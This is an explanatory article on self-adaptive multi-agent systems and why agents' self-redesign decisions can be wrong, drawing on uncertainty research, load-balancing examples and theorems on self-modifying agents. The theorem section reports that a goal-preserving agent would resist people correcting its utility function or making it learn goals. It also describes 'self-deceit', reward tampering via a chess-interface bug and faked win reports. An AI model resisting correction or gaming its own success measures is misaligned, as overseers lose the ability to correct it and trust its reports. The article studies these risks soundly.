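# Self-modification risks in self-adaptive multi-agent systems: why agents' redesign decisions may be wrong

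## Self-adaptive multi-agent systems and how they redesign themselves

A self-adaptive multi-agent system is a group of computer programs that work on a shared job, monitor their progress and change their own design while they run. The change may be small, such as a new value for a timer, or large, such as swapping duties, rewriting their own code or adding a program that no human planned. Engineers build such systems because they cannot foresee every condition in which software will run, and because repair by hand is slow. The drawback is that the programs, rather than a human designer, choose the next design, and they may choose badly. Research on the subject goes back to the early 1980s and now includes agents that run on large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and can write and edit code.

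### Agents and groups of agents

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions to reach a goal. A multi-agent system consists of several interacting agents, none of which controls the whole system. *Self-Adaptation Using Multiagent Systems* (Weyns and Georgeff, 2010) describes one that moves loads around a warehouse on driverless vehicles. Traditionally, a central server plans every trip. Researchers at K.U. Leuven and engineers at Egemin instead gave each vehicle and each transport task its own agent. A task agent requests offers from vehicles near its load and provisionally accepts one. Until the vehicle picks up the load, either side can drop the agreement for a better one, so a vehicle that finds a closer load can take that instead. In tests at industrial sites, this flexible assignment raised throughput by up to 50 per cent over fixed assignment, but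 it also doubled the bandwidth the system needed.

Self-adaptation means that a system changes its own behaviour or structure while running, in response to what it observes. Self-organisation is order that arises from agents' local interactions without central control. The warehouse has both, because its vehicles respond to blocked paths and new orders, and together they produce a workable timetable although no vehicle holds the whole of it. A data centre under one central manager could adapt itself without self-organisation. Weyns and Georgeff also note that, under the local approach, agents without global information can make myopic decisions.

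### Explicit organisations and local rules

A group of agents has an organisation, much as a firm does: a division of tasks, a set of roles, and lines of communication and authority. *Reorganisation and Self-organisation in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Picard, Hübner and colleagues, classifies systems by whether the agents have a model of their organisation. In some systems, each agent holds an explicit model that records the roles and which agents fill them, and the agents can reason about this model and rewrite it. The paper reserves the word "reorganisation" for deliberate change of this kind, whether the agents or an outside designer start it.

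Agents at the other end only follow local rules, and ants are the standard example. No ant has a description of how the colony is organised, but an observer can see that organisation, and it changes as individual ants change their neighbours or their specialism. Coalitions fall in between, because their members model their interactions with the agents around them but not the organisation as a whole.

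The choice between an explicit organisation and local rules affects how bad redesigns arise and how easily anyone can find them. With an explicit organisation, designers can check the specification and hold some conditions fixed, but they cannot list in advance every change that might be useful. The specified organisation may also differ from the real one. Picard and colleagues give the example of a school, which may not work the way its documents state. Systems of local rules adapt more freely, but designers struggle to predict the behaviour of the whole system or to show that it will ever settle. When such a system rearranges itself for the worse, the cause may be many small decisions, each of which looked reasonable to the agent that made it, rather than a single bad one.

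### The monitor, analyse, plan, execute loop

Many self-adaptive systems repeat some version of four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) gave this loop its best-known form. Kephart and Chess worked at IBM, which had warned in October 2001 that software was becoming too complex for people to install, tune and maintain. They proposed pairing each resource, such as a database or a printer, with a manager program. The manager collects measurements from the resource and its environment, analyses them, plans a response and carries it out, using shared knowledge at every step. Kephart and Chess regard each pair as an agent and a network of these pairs as a multi-agent system.

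In one hypothetical example, an accounting system installs an upgrade of five modules. Minutes later, test programs find wrong output in three of them, and the system goes back to its old version. A diagnosing agent then reads the log files and a map of the modules' dependencies, infers which of the three modules caused the fault, and sends a report to a human developer.

That map of dependencies is part of a runtime model, the representation of the system that agents update and reason from while the system runs. The agents in *Meta-Case-Based Reasoning* have a model of their own tasks, methods and knowledge, and they use it to revise themselves when their requirements change. In other systems, the model is an organisation chart or a few measured quantities such as message delay. In every case, the analysing and planning steps use only the model. They are connected to the real system only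 through the measurements it supplies and the changes made to it, so a plan that works in the model can still harm the real system.

### An agent that designs another agent

Brazier, Jonker and colleagues (2000), in *Deliberate Evolution in Multi-Agent Systems*, built an agent that redesigns a system as a designer would, with every step written in formal logic. Their system starts with a client, a personal assistant that serves the client, and an "external world" that represents everything material, including the agents' program code. When the assistant needs help gathering information, it adds a new agent, D, while the system is running.

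It begins with required properties. The assistant adopts a goal, perhaps from another agent, to have an agent with certain abilities, and it marks each requirement as essential or merely preferred. An earlier paper, Brazier, Jonker and colleagues (1998), in *The Role of Abilities of Agents in Re-design*, traces this stage in detail. There the first requirement is that D gathers information for an agent A, and the second is that D searches the internet for scientific publications. The prototype sets the second aside for later, since it concerns only subject knowledge, and breaks the first into four more specific requirements:

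- A can communicate with D in both directions.
- D can communicate with A in both directions.
- D can actively make observations in the world.
- The world can process D's observations.

It then splits two-way communication into sending and receiving, and keeps splitting requirements until each is specific enough to match a ready-made component.

The assistant also needs a description of the current system, which it gets by observing the external world. The description is a list of statements, such as that component c_01 corresponds to agent A, that component c_00 is the whole system, that c_00 contains c_01, and that a certain information link runs from c_01 to the world. To derive a structure, the assistant checks the description against one specific requirement at a time and, if a requirement is not met, adds a building block that meets it. In the published example, the resulting design,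 labelled dod_55, states that a new component c_05 corresponds to agent D and belongs to the whole system.

The running system has not changed up to this point. The assistant now performs the creation action, which instructs the external world to modify the system according to dod_55. The external world interrupts the parts that the change affects, stores their current information, alters their executable specification and restarts them from where they stopped. D is then a full member of the system. The assistant asks D a question, D makes observations and reports back, and the assistant answers the client.

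Brazier and colleagues showed with a working prototype that an agent can do all this. They did not measure whether the enlarged system served its client better than the old one, or than one a person might have designed. The assistant checks a description against a list of requirements, and the process ends once D is running. The group also describes the prototype's design process as "fairly linear", meaning that it generates and selects few options. Two members of the group later moved the designer out of the system, so that the agent under revision no longer revises itself. In *Automated servicing of agents*, Brazier and Wijngaards (2001) propose a separate facility that modifies agents when they need it, and *Structuring agents for adaptation* describes a similar "agent factory" that works from a blueprint of each agent.

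### From distributed problem solving to language models

Researchers in distributed problem solving, the branch of AI in which several programs divide one problem among them, have studied how a group of agents should be organised for its task and who should reorganise it when the task changes. In 1983, Daniel Corkill and Victor Lesser studied organisational self-design, in which an organisation's own members reorganise it. In their top-down version, one powerful agent monitors overall performance, designs alternatives and imposes the best one on the others. In Les Gasser and Toru Ishida's bottom-up version from 1991, each agent takes on or sheds work based on what it knows locally. This changes conditions for its neighbours, and the adjustments can spread until the whole organisation has changed.

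In their 1993 workshop paper *An Organizational Self-Design Model for Organizational Change*, So and Durfee divided top-down self-design into four tasks. First, an agent monitors performance and considers a change when performance falls below a threshold. Second, it designs alternative structures. Third, it estimates how well the current structure and each alternative would perform, and selects the best. Fourth, it implements the choice without stopping the group's work. IBM's loop, introduced ten years later, has nearly the same steps.

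Picard and colleagues survey later work. In a 2001 system by Bryan Horling and colleagues, a diagnostic component looks for faults in the organisation whenever the system departs from its predicted behaviour. In 2004, Hübner and colleagues had agents evaluate their own organisation and rewrite its specification, including the set of roles. By 2007, Sachin Kamboj and Keith Decker had agents that create new agents and merge existing ones to redistribute the work.

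In most of these systems, people supplied the building blocks for the redesign, the possible roles, or the dimensions along which a structure could vary. A language model can write parts that nobody supplied. In *Self-Evolving Software Agents*, Robol and Giorgini (2026) add a language model to a classical type of agent, which updates its beliefs, weighs its goals, commits to some of them and acts. The agent operates in a simulation inspired by the delivery game Deliveroo.js, and starts with a text description of this environment and a few basic commands. When it perceives something that its knowledge and goals cannot handle, a separate module uses the language model to write new goals and executable actions. The agent tries these out, keeps what succeeds and discards the rest.

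Robol and Giorgini report that the agent found workable goals from very little prior knowledge. They also report problems with inheritance (passing on behaviours that had worked before) and with robustness as the environment became more complex. They call the experiments preliminary and publish no figures, so the work shows that the method is feasible but not how often it goes wrong.

Other recent systems build helpers on demand, much as the personal assistant did. An industry article, AI Accelerator Institute's *8 ways self-evolving AI agents are about to change how we build*, describes AgentFactory, in which a master agent works out what kind of specialist a new task needs and builds it from scratch. Some language-model agents edit their own harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn a model into an agent.

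### What agents can change

These systems differ most in what they let agents change. The table orders the possible changes by reach, meaning how much of the system's later behaviour each can affect.

| What changes | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | A setting in an otherwise unchanged program | A manager tunes a database that has hundreds of settings |
| Rules | How an agent picks among actions it already has | An agent in a factory switches its strategy for routing work pieces |
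| Links | Which agents deal with which | A vehicle drops one transport task for a closer one |
| Roles | Which duties exist and who performs them | Surveillance drones replace a leader that is short of computing power |
| Code | The programs themselves, including whole new agents | The personal assistant adds agent D |
| The redesign procedure | How agents propose, judge and keep later changes | An agent rewrites the component that evaluates its work |

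Kephart and Chess note that tuning one large subsystem can have unexpected effects on everything connected to it, so a change of parameters can do more damage than a new piece of code. Bölöni and Marinescu, in *Adaptation and mutation in multi-agent systems and beyond*, distinguish the size of the altered part from the size of the effect. They call a change weak if the modified system still meets the same informal requirements as before, and strong if it radically alters what the system is for. They also ask whether the system keeps running during the change, who started the change, and what technique they used. The technique affects recovery, because people can reverse an add-on that a program accepts through a purpose-built interface but cannot always reverse changes made in other ways.

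A mistaken change to the redesign procedure affects every later decision, including whether to undo that change. Most builders have kept this procedure fixed. *Self-Modifying Agents*, a newsletter article (Fuqua, 2026), observes that in most self-improving AI systems the agent improves while the component that evaluates it stays as people first designed it. The article also reports on a new approach that removes this restriction.

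### Three senses of a wrong redesign

Whether a redesign is wrong depends on how it is measured, and people can disagree about the measure. Bölöni and Marinescu give the example of the TiVo 2.0 upgrade, which removed functions that owners of the digital video recorder already had. The company benefited from the change, but many users thought it malicious. The measure here is what the people responsible for a system want from it, which may differ from the score the agents calculate. Kephart and Chess expected self-managing systems to reduce human error overall but greatly magnify the consequences of any error people make in specifying goals. Agents that faithfully pursue a badly specified goal can produce a redesign that is wrong in any of the three senses that follow.

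**Worse than leaving the system alone.** The comparison is with what the unchanged system would have done in the same conditions, which is not the same as its past performance. If orders double and the agents reorganise, deliveries may slow down even though the reorganisation helped. So and Durfee give a case simple enough to calculate. One agent that adds N numbers needs a time of Nτ, where τ is the time to process one number. The agents could instead form a tree, in which each agent splits its list in half and passes the halves down, until the agents at the bottom add two numbers each and the sums travel back up. If a message takes a time δ that is at least as long as τ, the tree needs

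3δ(log₂N − 1) + τ(log₂N + 1).

A tree of fifteen agents adds sixteen numbers in 14τ if a message takes as long as an addition (δ = τ), while a single agent takes 16τ. If messages take three times as long (δ = 3τ), the tree needs 32τ, twice as long as the single agent. Whether the reorganisation is an improvement or a mistake therefore depends on one number in the runtime model, the ratio of message time to addition time. Picard and colleagues point out that a group may also be failing because its purpose is impossible to achieve, in which case no reorganisation could help.

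A redesign can improve on the old system and still be much worse than what a competent human designer would have chosen. An agent that considers few options, like the prototype of Brazier and colleagues, can make such a choice even when every option it considers is sound. A fair comparison gives the human the same information and the same time as the agent. Nobody can redraw a warehouse timetable every few seconds, so the human alternative there is a scheme fixed in advance, and the vehicles' own choices did better than such a scheme.

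A change may improve the system now but make it worse later. It may cause a regression, the loss of something the system could do before, which may stay hidden until that ability is needed again. Other agents may also respond to the change. Kephart and Chess warn that agents that keep adapting to one another may never converge, even if nothing outside the system changes, and that researchers had already observed such instabilities. A gain that one agent measures on the first day can disappear once neighbouring agents have adjusted. Tests run minutes after an upgrade, as in the accounting example, would catch an immediate fault but miss this later loss.

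## How each step of a redesign decision can go wrong

Researchers on self-adaptive software mostly treat wrong redesign decisions as a problem of uncertainty. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) adopts software engineer Danny Weyns's definition of uncertainty as any departure from certain knowledge that may lower confidence in the decisions a system bases on that knowledge.

Several groups have classified the sources of uncertainty in self-adaptive systems. Ramirez, Jensen and Cheng (2012), in *A Taxonomy of Uncertainty for Dynamically Adaptive Systems*, define 26 terms and sort them by whether the uncertainty arises in the requirements, design or run-time phase. Uncertainty that isn't resolved in one phase carries over to the next. A later taxonomy by Sara Mahdavi-Hezavehi and colleagues sorts 23 sources of uncertainty by location, such as the system's models, goals or environment.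 Both taxonomies draw on published research, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

### One decision on a news website

In *The Uncertainty Interaction Problem in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Cámara, Troya and colleagues apply the later taxonomy to Znn.com, a simple news website with a single controller. The controller can switch on another server, block suspicious visitors, make visitors pass a test that bots usually fail, or lower the quality of the content. If requests surge and the controller considers switching on a server, it can make a different mistake at each step of the decision, and so can a group of agents that redesigns itself.

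The controller starts from incomplete measurements. They give the request rate as an average over some period, which smooths out brief jumps, and they don't show whether a visitor is a person or a bot. An agent in a group usually has even less information. *On Decentralized Self-Adaptation* (Weyns, Malek and Andersson, 2010) describes cameras along a motorway that detect traffic jams without a control centre. Each camera covers a short stretch of road, so the cameras have to combine their data to find where a long jam begins and ends. Weyns and colleagues call partial knowledge the norm in such systems and conclude that it forces each unit into sub-optimal solutions. Having the units share everything they know would not work in a large system.

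A measurement may be out of date by the time it reaches the runtime model. The later taxonomy calls a gap between the model and the real system "model drift". Language-model agents with lasting memory have the same problem. In *Mitigating Uncertainty Interactions in GenAI-based Adaptive Systems*, Vaidhyanathan, Villegas and colleagues (2026) discuss agents that manage cloud computing. They argue that stale memory matters more than the limit on how much text a language model can take in at once, because a larger limit does not help an agent that fills the space with outdated facts. Their position paper gives illustrative cases but no measurements, although outdated data have also caused outages in real self-managing systems.

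The next step is to diagnose what caused the surge on the news site. It may come from readers who followed a popular link, or from an attacker who floods the site with requests to overwhelm it. Both cause more requests and slower replies, so they look alike. Adding a server is sensible if the visitors are readers, but if they are bots, the site pays for a server to answer the attacker when blocking the bots might have been cheaper.

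Even with the right diagnosis, the controller has to predict how a change of structure will affect behaviour. In the example, its model assumes that a new server cuts response time by 500 milliseconds and costs 5 dollars an hour. The real effect varies, and a third or fourth server may not bring the same gain as the first. Prediction is hard even when an agent only adds behaviours. Bölöni and Marinescu prove that adding a new set of behaviours to an agent cannot stop it from reaching its goal, provided that the new behaviours change nothing that the old ones take as input. However, they consider it very difficult or impossible to check this condition automatically, and their model ignores competition for resources such as memory. The agent may therefore be unable to confirm that an addition is safe.

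The controller then needs a measure of success to choose among its options. Znn.com uses a weighted sum,

U = w₁ × (score for speed) + w₂ × (score for cost),

where the weights add up to one. Suppose that one option scores 0.70 and another 0.65, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.2. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the first option is really better with a probability of only about 55 per cent. Cámara and colleagues would choose the second, because its score is less uncertain. The weights are also open to doubt, since the people responsible for the site may not have decided when security matters more than cost. Hezavehi (2025), in *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems*, adds that a change made for one goal can harm others, and that many small harms can gradually pull a system away from its goals.

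A measure can fail more completely if the agent can alter its own records. Bölöni and Marinescu define an agent's goal as a test on its knowledge base, because the agent has no direct access to the world. The agent can then pass the test by changing the knowledge base without changing the world, which they call "self-deceit".

Finally, the controller has to carry out the change, and the timing may be wrong. A new server takes between a few seconds and several minutes to start. If the surge ends first, the controller has to switch the server off again. If the two changes do more harm than good, it should have done nothing. Agents in a group also have to synchronise their changes. Weyns and colleagues warn that a change which several units must complete together can severely disrupt the system.

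Errors that are harmless alone can do damage in combination. Cámara and colleagues show this with a controller that acts when response time passes a limit and a model that stores response times only in coarse steps. Suppose the limit is 950 milliseconds, the model rounds to the nearest 200, and a sensor reports a true response time of 880 as 920. The sensor's error alone would not trigger a change, because 920 is below the limit. Rounding alone would not either, because 880 becomes 800. With both errors, the reported 920 becomes 1,000, and the controller starts a server the site does not need.

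Such errors can spread among language-model agents. Vaidhyanathan and colleagues describe how one agent invents a result and stores it in shared memory, and a second agent then uses it to set a tool's parameters. Someone who examined only one of the agents would miss part of the chain of errors.

### How agents diagnose their own organisation

Znn.com's controller diagnoses a change in traffic, whereas agents that reorganise themselves have to find faults in how they work together, which they cannot observe directly. Horling, Benyo and Lesser built a system in which agents infer such faults from symptoms (*Using Self-Diagnosis to Adapt Organizational Structures*, 1999).

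The agents are factories, which make goods and need materials from one another, and transporters, which carry the materials. In one example, two transporters each serve a different factory and run at half capacity. Another factory then receives an order and needs a transporter, but none is free. The transporters can work out that one of them could serve both original factories, with a slight delay for the extra stop, which would free the other for the new order.

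Each agent has two versions of a task model. The "subjective view" contains everything the agent believes it could do, and the "conditioned view" contains what the current organisation allows it to do. Agents normally plan from the conditioned view, so they reorganise by editing it. For example, a factory might delete a transporter from its list. A third, "objective" view contains the true set of options, but no agent can read it.

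As Horling and colleagues describe it, a diagnosis passes through three layers:

- **Symptoms.** Some components record events inside and around the agent. Others learn what to expect and record any departure from it.
- **Diagnoses.** A causal model, which is a graph of possible faults, leads from easily detected symptoms to more precise explanations. An action may have failed for lack of a resource, for instance, and the resource may have run out because the agents did not coordinate their use of it.
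- **Reactions.** When confidence in a diagnosis passes a threshold, the system proposes remedies. The agent could coordinate its use of the resource in future, or stop performing the action.

A component called the inducer then chooses among the remedies, and an effect monitor checks whether the changes worked.

A diagnosis based on a single event deserves little confidence, so the system can collect more evidence before acting on it. A low confidence threshold for acting leads to changes based on chance events, while a high one leaves real faults in place for longer. Agents also cannot diagnose a fault that is missing from their causal model. The weakest part was the inducer. The version that Horling and colleagues tested applied every remedy it found without comparing remedies or weighing their drawbacks, so two sensible remedies could have worked against each other.

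Horling and colleagues tested the system in a simulation with four factories and four transporters. The transporters' routes passed through doorways that let only one through at a time. In one run the organisation stayed fixed. In a second the agents could diagnose only how work was shared among the transporters, and in a third they could also diagnose conflicts over routes. The table gives the average time factories took to gather materials and finish a product, for the fastest and slowest of five products.

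| Run | Fastest product | Slowest product |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed organisation | 94.5 | 422.0 |
| Diagnosis of workload | 88.4 | 118.9 |
| Diagnosis of workload and routes | 90.0 | 99.6 |

Diagnosis clearly helped, but the fixed organisation was arbitrary, and Horling and colleagues acknowledge that its poor results depend on that choice. The experiment therefore shows that agents can repair a poor design, but it does not compare them with a competent human designer.

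The second and third runs ended with similar results for most products, although the agents had made very different changes. A good result is therefore weak evidence that the agents found the real fault, since they may have only compensated for it. If conditions change, a remedy for the wrong fault may stop working.

### Agents that are part of what they change

Most research on self-adaptive software separates the managing part of a system from the part it manages. Znn.com's controller, for example, changes the servers but not itself. An agent that redesigns itself or its own group lacks this separation, which creates two difficulties that an outside designer does not have.

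One problem is that the agent's model has to include the agent itself. To predict how the group will behave after a change, the agent must predict its own later decisions, which depend on its model. A complete model would therefore have to contain a copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on. The agent has to simplify, and it may leave out the part that the redesign will affect.

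A redesign can also remove the evidence that would have revealed a mistake. In Horling and colleagues' system, agents that notice a regular pattern in their work can set up standing commitments and so exchange fewer messages. If the pattern later changes, the messages they no longer send might have been the first sign of the change. Weyns and colleagues allow for one unit to monitor and adapt another, which would help, but the top unit still has nothing above it to correct its errors.

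An agent's prediction also depends on what the other agents are changing at the same time. An engineer can usually keep the rest of a system unchanged while redesigning one part, but when agents all redesign at once, each bases its plans on a system that the others are about to change.

### Ten agents and two servers

A redesign decision can go wrong even when no agent has measured or diagnosed anything incorrectly. In a small example, ten agents each own one job. Eight jobs run on server X and two on server Y, and a job runs faster when it shares its server with fewer others. All ten agents see the correct number of jobs on each server and can move their own jobs at the same time.

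An agent on server X reasons that if it moves, its job will be one of three on Y instead of one of eight on X. This is correct as long as the others stay where they are. But all eight agents on X reason the same way and move, which leaves no jobs on X and ten on Y. All ten agents then see that X is empty and move there, and the jobs keep switching between the two servers without end.

A single designer with the same information would move three jobs and stop. The agents could reach the same result by taking turns and checking the count before each move. The counts would go to 7 and 3, then 6 and 4, then 5 and 5, at which point no agent gains by moving.

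If the agents have to move simultaneously, they can decide at random whether to move. *Distributed Selfish Load Balancing* analyses a rule in which each agent picks a server at random. If its own server has at least two more jobs than the one it picked, the agent moves with probability 1 minus the ratio of the smaller load to the larger. With eight agents on X and two on Y, an agent on X picks Y with probability 1/2 and then moves with probability 1 − 2/8 = 3/4, so its overall chance of moving is 3/8. On average, 8 × 3/8 = 3 agents move and each server ends up with five.

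The rule works for any two loads. If the fuller server has *a* jobs and the other has *b*, the average number of moves is

a × ½ × (1 − b/a) = (a − b)/2,

which is exactly half the difference.

The number of agents that move can differ from the average. Exactly three move in about 28 per cent of cases, and between two and four move in about 73 per cent. The result is more uneven than the original 8 and 2 in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. The agents repeat the rule with the new counts until the split is even. The table compares the results after one round by how many jobs, on average, are on a job's server, including the job itself.

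| What the agents do | Jobs on X and Y | Jobs on an average job's server |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 and 2 | 6.8 |
| All move to the emptier server | 0 and 10 | 10 |
| Each on X moves with probability 3/8 | 5 and 5 on average | 5.4 on average |
| A single designer moves three jobs | 5 and 5 | 5 |

The simultaneous move is therefore worse than leaving the system alone and worse than what a designer would choose. The random rule comes close to the designer's result without anyone giving orders. Agents also have little reason to break it, because if the other seven agents on X follow the rule, an agent there can expect 5.4 jobs on its server if it stays and 5.6 if it moves.

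Real agents rarely have a correct, current count, and outdated counts produce the same swings. *Efficiency through disinformation* models clients that choose whichever of two servers seems to have the shorter wait. When their information arrives late, the load swings back and forth between the servers. The servers can reduce the swings by giving false information or turning some clients away, but the system then adapts less well to real changes.

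*Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013) traces this line of research to 1988, when Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg described large groups of agents that choose resources using old information. According to *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, delays combined with competition for resources can cause both regular swings and chaos, which keeps the system far from its best performance. Diversity among the agents can restore stability, much as the random rule does by making identical agents act differently.

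### When control loops interfere

The ten agents all follow the same rule and have the same goal, but agents with different goals can also undo each other's work. Suppose Znn.com had two managers instead of one controller. The first switches on a server whenever replies are too slow, and the second switches one off whenever costs are too high. During a long surge, each would keep reversing the other's changes, and the site would pay to start servers that soon shut down. A single controller avoids this by weighing speed and cost in one sum.

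In IBM's design for self-managing systems, a higher manager can coordinate the managers below it. Weyns and colleagues point out that the design has no explicit way for managers to coordinate as equals, which they need to do if central control is impossible. At each step of the loop, these managers have to work together to share measurements, analyse them, negotiate over plans and synchronise changes. This uses computing power and slows each decision.

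Weyns and colleagues also describe a system that moves software components between computers to improve its quality of service. They warn that in very unstable conditions, the system may keep moving components and make the service worse. This would be extremely difficult to detect without a central authority. They do not report a case in which it happened.

### Agents compared with a human designer

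The agents in the two-server example had the same counts as the designer, but they did worse because they had no way to decide who would move. A program with authority over all ten jobs could have solved the problem as well as the designer did, so some of the apparent advantage of human designers comes from central control rather than better knowledge or judgement.

Other advantages are more specific to people. A human designer can ask a system's owners what they want, or may already know it even if nobody has written it down. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues' work on self-driving functions for cars, cruise control must switch off and alert the driver if it cannot keep a safe distance. The requirements do not specify whether the car should then keep steering itself within its lane. An engineer who notices the gap can raise it before the car is on the road, whereas the running software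 has to either keep steering or stop steering. A human designer can also test a design before anyone depends on it.

Bölöni and Marinescu also give people a large role in the process. They want designers to specify in advance which agents may change, what should trigger a change and what kind of change it should be. They add that no design method can handle agents that change at random.

The arguments for letting agents decide are that they are fast, have current data and know local conditions. Hezavehi stresses that human supervision is slow and costly, and Ramirez and colleagues that human foresight is limited. Horling and colleagues accept that an organisation fixed in advance is simple and direct, but consider it impractical when there are many different agents and goals, and poorly suited to changing conditions.

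Neither side's advantages are certain. People also overlook options. Ramirez and colleagues reused an existing cruise-control design to save effort, so they never considered one that kept a larger distance between cars. Current data may also be wrong. In one of the group's case studies, unreliable sensors left a car unable to calculate its speed and its distance from another vehicle, and the two collided in some scenarios.

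Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*, surveyed people who work on such systems. Of 53 respondents, 52 thought that uncertainty should be handled both during design and while the system runs. The most common reason was that people can prepare strategies in advance, which the system then applies and completes with what it learns in operation. The random rule for the two servers divides the work this way, since people choose the rule and the agents supply the current counts.

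In a second round with 51 participants, over 70 per cent believed that engineers can build self-adaptive systems that cope with unanticipated changes. These opinions are informed, but they come from people who build such systems. Only 17 of the 53 respondents in the first round said they dealt with uncertainty systematically.

Whether a person or the agents would do better at redesigning a system depends on quantities that differ from system to system. Suppose a person needs a week to design and test a new organisation, while agents need a minute to produce a worse one. If conditions change every day, the person's design always arrives too late. But the agents' head start matters little if conditions stay the same for a year, and a hidden flaw in their design can do harm for months. The comparison also depends on how often agents misjudge a change, how much harm each mistake does and whether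 they can undo it. Proofs can limit some of these losses under stated assumptions, but the rest have to be measured.

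## What mathematical proofs say about self-modifying agents

Computer scientists have proved a few theorems about agents that can rewrite themselves. A theorem holds for every agent that meets its assumptions, which no experiment can establish, but it may not hold for other agents. Most of these theorems are about how much worse a single agent may do, judged by its original goal, because it can modify itself.

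### When the option to self-modify does no harm

In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because a later version that still pursues a goal is more likely to achieve it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument and found that it holds only for agents that plan in a particular way.

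The agent in their model repeatedly acts and then observes the result. Its policy is the rule that picks each action, given everything that has happened so far. Its utility function scores each step between 0 and 1. Later scores count for less, because the agent multiplies a score by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, for every step of delay. Its total is

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a score ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same score now. An agent that scores 1 at every step forever gets the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

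Every action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. The agent stays as it is if it selects its current one. It can make almost any change at any time, which gives it more power over itself than any real program has.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the model with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. Because of a bug in the interface, typing a certain command instead of a move replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future.

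| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy assumed to choose later actions | Response to the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either | Uses it, because every future then scores 1 |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | Is indifferent, and may use it by accident |
| Realistic | The current one | The one it will have by then | Leaves it alone |

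The realistic agent leaves the bug alone because it predicts that its altered successor would stop trying to win, which is a loss according to its current utility function. The general proof follows the same reasoning. Suppose the agent's first policy is optimal, and the agent considers a successor that would act worse in some situation the successor might meet. Selecting that successor has a lower value than making the same move and staying unchanged, so an optimal agent does not select it. Any successor it selects is therefore also optimal, and the argument repeats at the next step.

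The agent may still modify itself, for example to run faster, but its later versions score as well by the original utility function as the unmodified agent would have. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) covered only agents that require a definite gain before they modify themselves. Everitt and colleagues showed that the result holds however agents break ties.

Self-modification is therefore harmless to an agent under four conditions:

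- Its first policy is optimal for its beliefs and its utility function.
- It predicts how each modification would change its later actions.
- It scores the predicted future with its current utility function.
- Modifications do not directly affect its scores or what the environment shows it.

These conditions do not make the agent safe in a wider sense. The theorem measures harm by the agent's own beliefs and its first utility function, and either may be wrong. If people put a mistake into the utility function and later try to correct it, the realistic agent will resist, for the same reason that it left the chess bug alone. If people want it to learn its goals gradually, it has a reason to turn itself into an agent that stops learning them. It may also remove its own habit of exploring if exploration lowers its utility. The theorem covers only changes to the agent, so the chess player might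 still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins, which would resemble the "self-deceit" that Bölöni and Marinescu describe.

### How a small error of choice can grow

No real agent is a perfect optimiser with perfect knowledge. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the same model and studied four kinds of imperfect agent. In the first three, a small number ε measures the size of the imperfection:

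- An ε-optimiser makes slightly poor choices. The future it can expect is worth at most ε less than the best one available.
- An ε-misaligned agent has a slightly wrong utility function, which misjudges each step by at most ε.
- An ε-ignorant agent has slightly wrong beliefs. When it predicts its next observation, no probability is off by more than ε.
- An impatient agent discounts the future too heavily, with a γ that is smaller than the correct discount factor.

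The last three choose perfectly, but from faulty knowledge. For each kind of agent, Tětek and colleagues calculated the most it can lose from step t onwards, compared with the best it could still achieve from there.

| Agent | Largest possible loss | With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| ε-optimiser that can modify itself | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ) | From 0.01 at step 1 to 10 |
| ε-misaligned | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 at every step |
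| ε-ignorant | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | About 1.65 at every step |

The bound for impatience is longer. Let γ₀ be the correct discount factor, and let k be the smallest whole number for which γᵏ is at most ½. The agent can then lose up to

(γ₀ᵏ + γ₀ᵏ⁻¹ − 1)/(1 − γ₀) − (γ₀/γ)ᵏ⁻¹ × (γᵏ + γᵏ⁻¹ − 1)/(1 − γ).

If the correct factor is 0.95 and the agent uses 0.9, then k is 7 and the agent can lose up to about 8.5 out of an attainable 20. The loss is greatest when the agent must choose between getting full scores only for the first six or seven steps and getting full scores only after them. The impatient agent values the two options about equally, although the second is worth far more. This loss is large, but it does not grow as the agent modifies itself.

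Only the loss from imperfect optimisation grows with time, because the agent discounts future losses. At step 1, it multiplies a loss expected at step t by γᵗ⁻¹. A plan that is within ε of the best at step 1 may therefore include a loss as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step t. With γ = 0.9, the possible loss doubles about every six and a half steps.

| Step | Imperfect optimisation | Wrong utility function | Wrong beliefs |
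|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 45 | 1.03 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 50 | 1.75 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 67 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.65 |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that loses nearly this much. It has two actions, one that scores 1 and one that scores 0, and at every step it selects a successor. With the numbers above, the first 66 versions take the action that scores 1, and every version from step 67 onwards takes the one that scores 0. Discounted to step 1, the lost scores total 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, so the plan is within 0.01 of perfect when evaluated at that step.

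More careful optimisation delays this outcome but does not prevent it. If ε is ten times smaller, the bound reaches 10 at step 89 instead of step 67, a delay of only 22 steps. A longer planning horizon helps more. With γ = 0.99, the attainable value is 100, and an error of the same relative size as the original (ε = 0.1) cannot lead to a total loss before step 689.

The bound is also an average over all possible outcomes, so a loss can come much sooner in an unlikely case. Suppose the agent selects a successor that would score nothing after an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The successor would lose 9 if the event occurred, but the expected loss is only 0.009, so the agent still counts as a 0.01-optimiser.

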